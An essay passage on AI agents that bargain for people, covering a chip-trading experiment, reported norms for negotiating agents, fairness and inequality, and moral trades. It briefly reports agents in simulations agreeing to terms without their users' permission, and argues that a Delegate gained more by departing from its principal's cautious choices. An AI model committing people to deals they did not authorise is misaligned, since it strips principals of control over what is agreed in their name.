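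The 243 participants played bargaining games in groups of three. Each player had coloured chips and a private list of what each colour was worth to them. The researchers had assigned these values at random. On a turn, one player might offer seven red chips for three green ones. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns.

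Everyone played three games, with a different kind of help available in each:

- An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could follow, change or ignore.
- A Coach commented on a move that the player had already thought of.
- A Delegate made the move itself.

The Advisor, Coach and Delegate all used the same AI model, which was better at the game than people were, and players could choose on every turn whether to use it. Players liked the Advisor best, with 44% preferring it and 19% preferring the Delegate. But only the Delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. With the Advisor and the Coach, players changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to the cautious trades they would have made without help.

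Players without assistance also gained 21.6% more, because the Delegates kept proposing trades that were good for both sides. The Delegates found trades that people would have missed, which increased the total gains. In the employees' market, by contrast, a stronger agent got a better price partly at the other side's expense.

This result is a problem for the definition from Jarrett and colleagues, under which a faithful agent would have bargained as timidly as its principal. The Delegate did better because it didn't do what its principal would have done. Most people would rather have the extra money, and in this game they would be right, since the researchers had fixed the value of every chip.

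Zhu and colleagues could treat people's overrides as lost value because their players had no values to discover. In a dispute about values, a person may override an agent because they have realized something about what they value. Suppose Paul's agent proposes paying Ines €30 a month to put up with bacon on weekdays. Given everything Paul has told the agent, this is an excellent deal, but he deletes the offer. He may have rejected it because it felt awkward, or he may have realized that he doesn't want to pay a friend to ignore her conscience. An agent bargaining for Paul's reflective values would have to ask him why he deleted it.

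### Rules for agents that negotiate

In October 2026, 凤凰网 relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was working on norms for models that negotiate with each other. Unnamed people familiar with the work said the company had asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while still caring whether the result is fair. By their account, Anthropic wanted agents to be sceptical but not paranoid, and was considering how wary an agent should be of the one on the other side and how often it should check with its user. Anthropic declined to comment.

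It had also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. That could have helped with some of the failures in Liu's simulations, where agents agreed to terms without permission. A signed document would be less useful to someone still making up their mind, because it records what they wanted on the day they signed. They could amend it later, but the Habermolt users' record with revisions isn't encouraging.

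Lawyers are a natural model, since Aguirre and colleagues also based loyalty on professional duties. But a lawyer usually works within a system of judges and laws, and can leave much of the job of ensuring fairness to them, while two agents negotiating over a flat can rely only on each other for that. If both agents follow a norm of seeking a fair result, somebody has to decide what is fair, and a company whose models negotiated for millions of people would in effect be choosing some of the weights in Harsanyi's sum. Narrower norms, such as bans on deception and on extracting the other side's secrets, would leave more of that choice to the principals, but would also preserve any advantage the richer or better-represented side had.

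According to 凤凰网, Vaccaro thinks capable models could negotiate expertly for people who have never had the time to learn how or the money to hire someone. But if the people with the most resources are also the main users of the strongest agents, the technology could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Norms about honesty would do little to prevent this, because the Opus agents got better prices without needing to cheat.

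### From snowboards to values

Trading household goods is close to the easiest case for bargaining. Anyone who dislikes the offers can keep what they own, so nobody has to argue about what happens without a deal. Such a sale hardly affects anyone except the buyer and the seller. They can use money to split the gain in any proportion, and Anthropic had given everyone the same $100 to start with. In a dispute about what a whole community should allow, people would have to live under the result even if they disliked it, and they would disagree about what each side was entitled to at the start.

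The employees had also volunteered, worked for the same company, and expected to see each other again. Their agents all ran on Claude, so some of the goodwill in these markets may have come from shared training. Strangers with conflicting moral views, or companies trying to make a profit, might instruct their agents very differently.

Moral trades are the closest link between the two kinds of bargaining. When Victoria's friend gives up meat in return for her donation, each gives up something they value less for something they value more, as two people do when they swap books. The book market suggests that agents could handle such an exchange but might badly misjudge what each side would accept. Victoria's views on how much animal suffering outweighs a given donation are probably harder to learn in five minutes than her taste in novels, and she may never have thought about the question.

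Victoria would also find it harder to notice a bad deal. The man with two snowboards could see the mistake as soon as he got home. But a promise to stop eating meat has no going rate, so if a weaker agent got her half of what a stronger one could have, she would have even less to compare the deal with than the employees did.

None of these trials compared an agent's choices with what its principal would have wanted after reflection. The book experiment scored agents against people's current rankings, the chip game used values the researchers had made up, and the Habermolt judges worked from what users had already told their agents. A deliberative poll could provide a partial test. Before the weekend of deliberation, an agent would interview each participant and predict their answers on Sunday. If its predictions were closer to the Sunday answers than the participant's earlier answers were,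 it would have learned something about how reflection would change the participant's views. The agents could then bargain using those predictions, and the participants could decide on Sunday whether to accept the deal.
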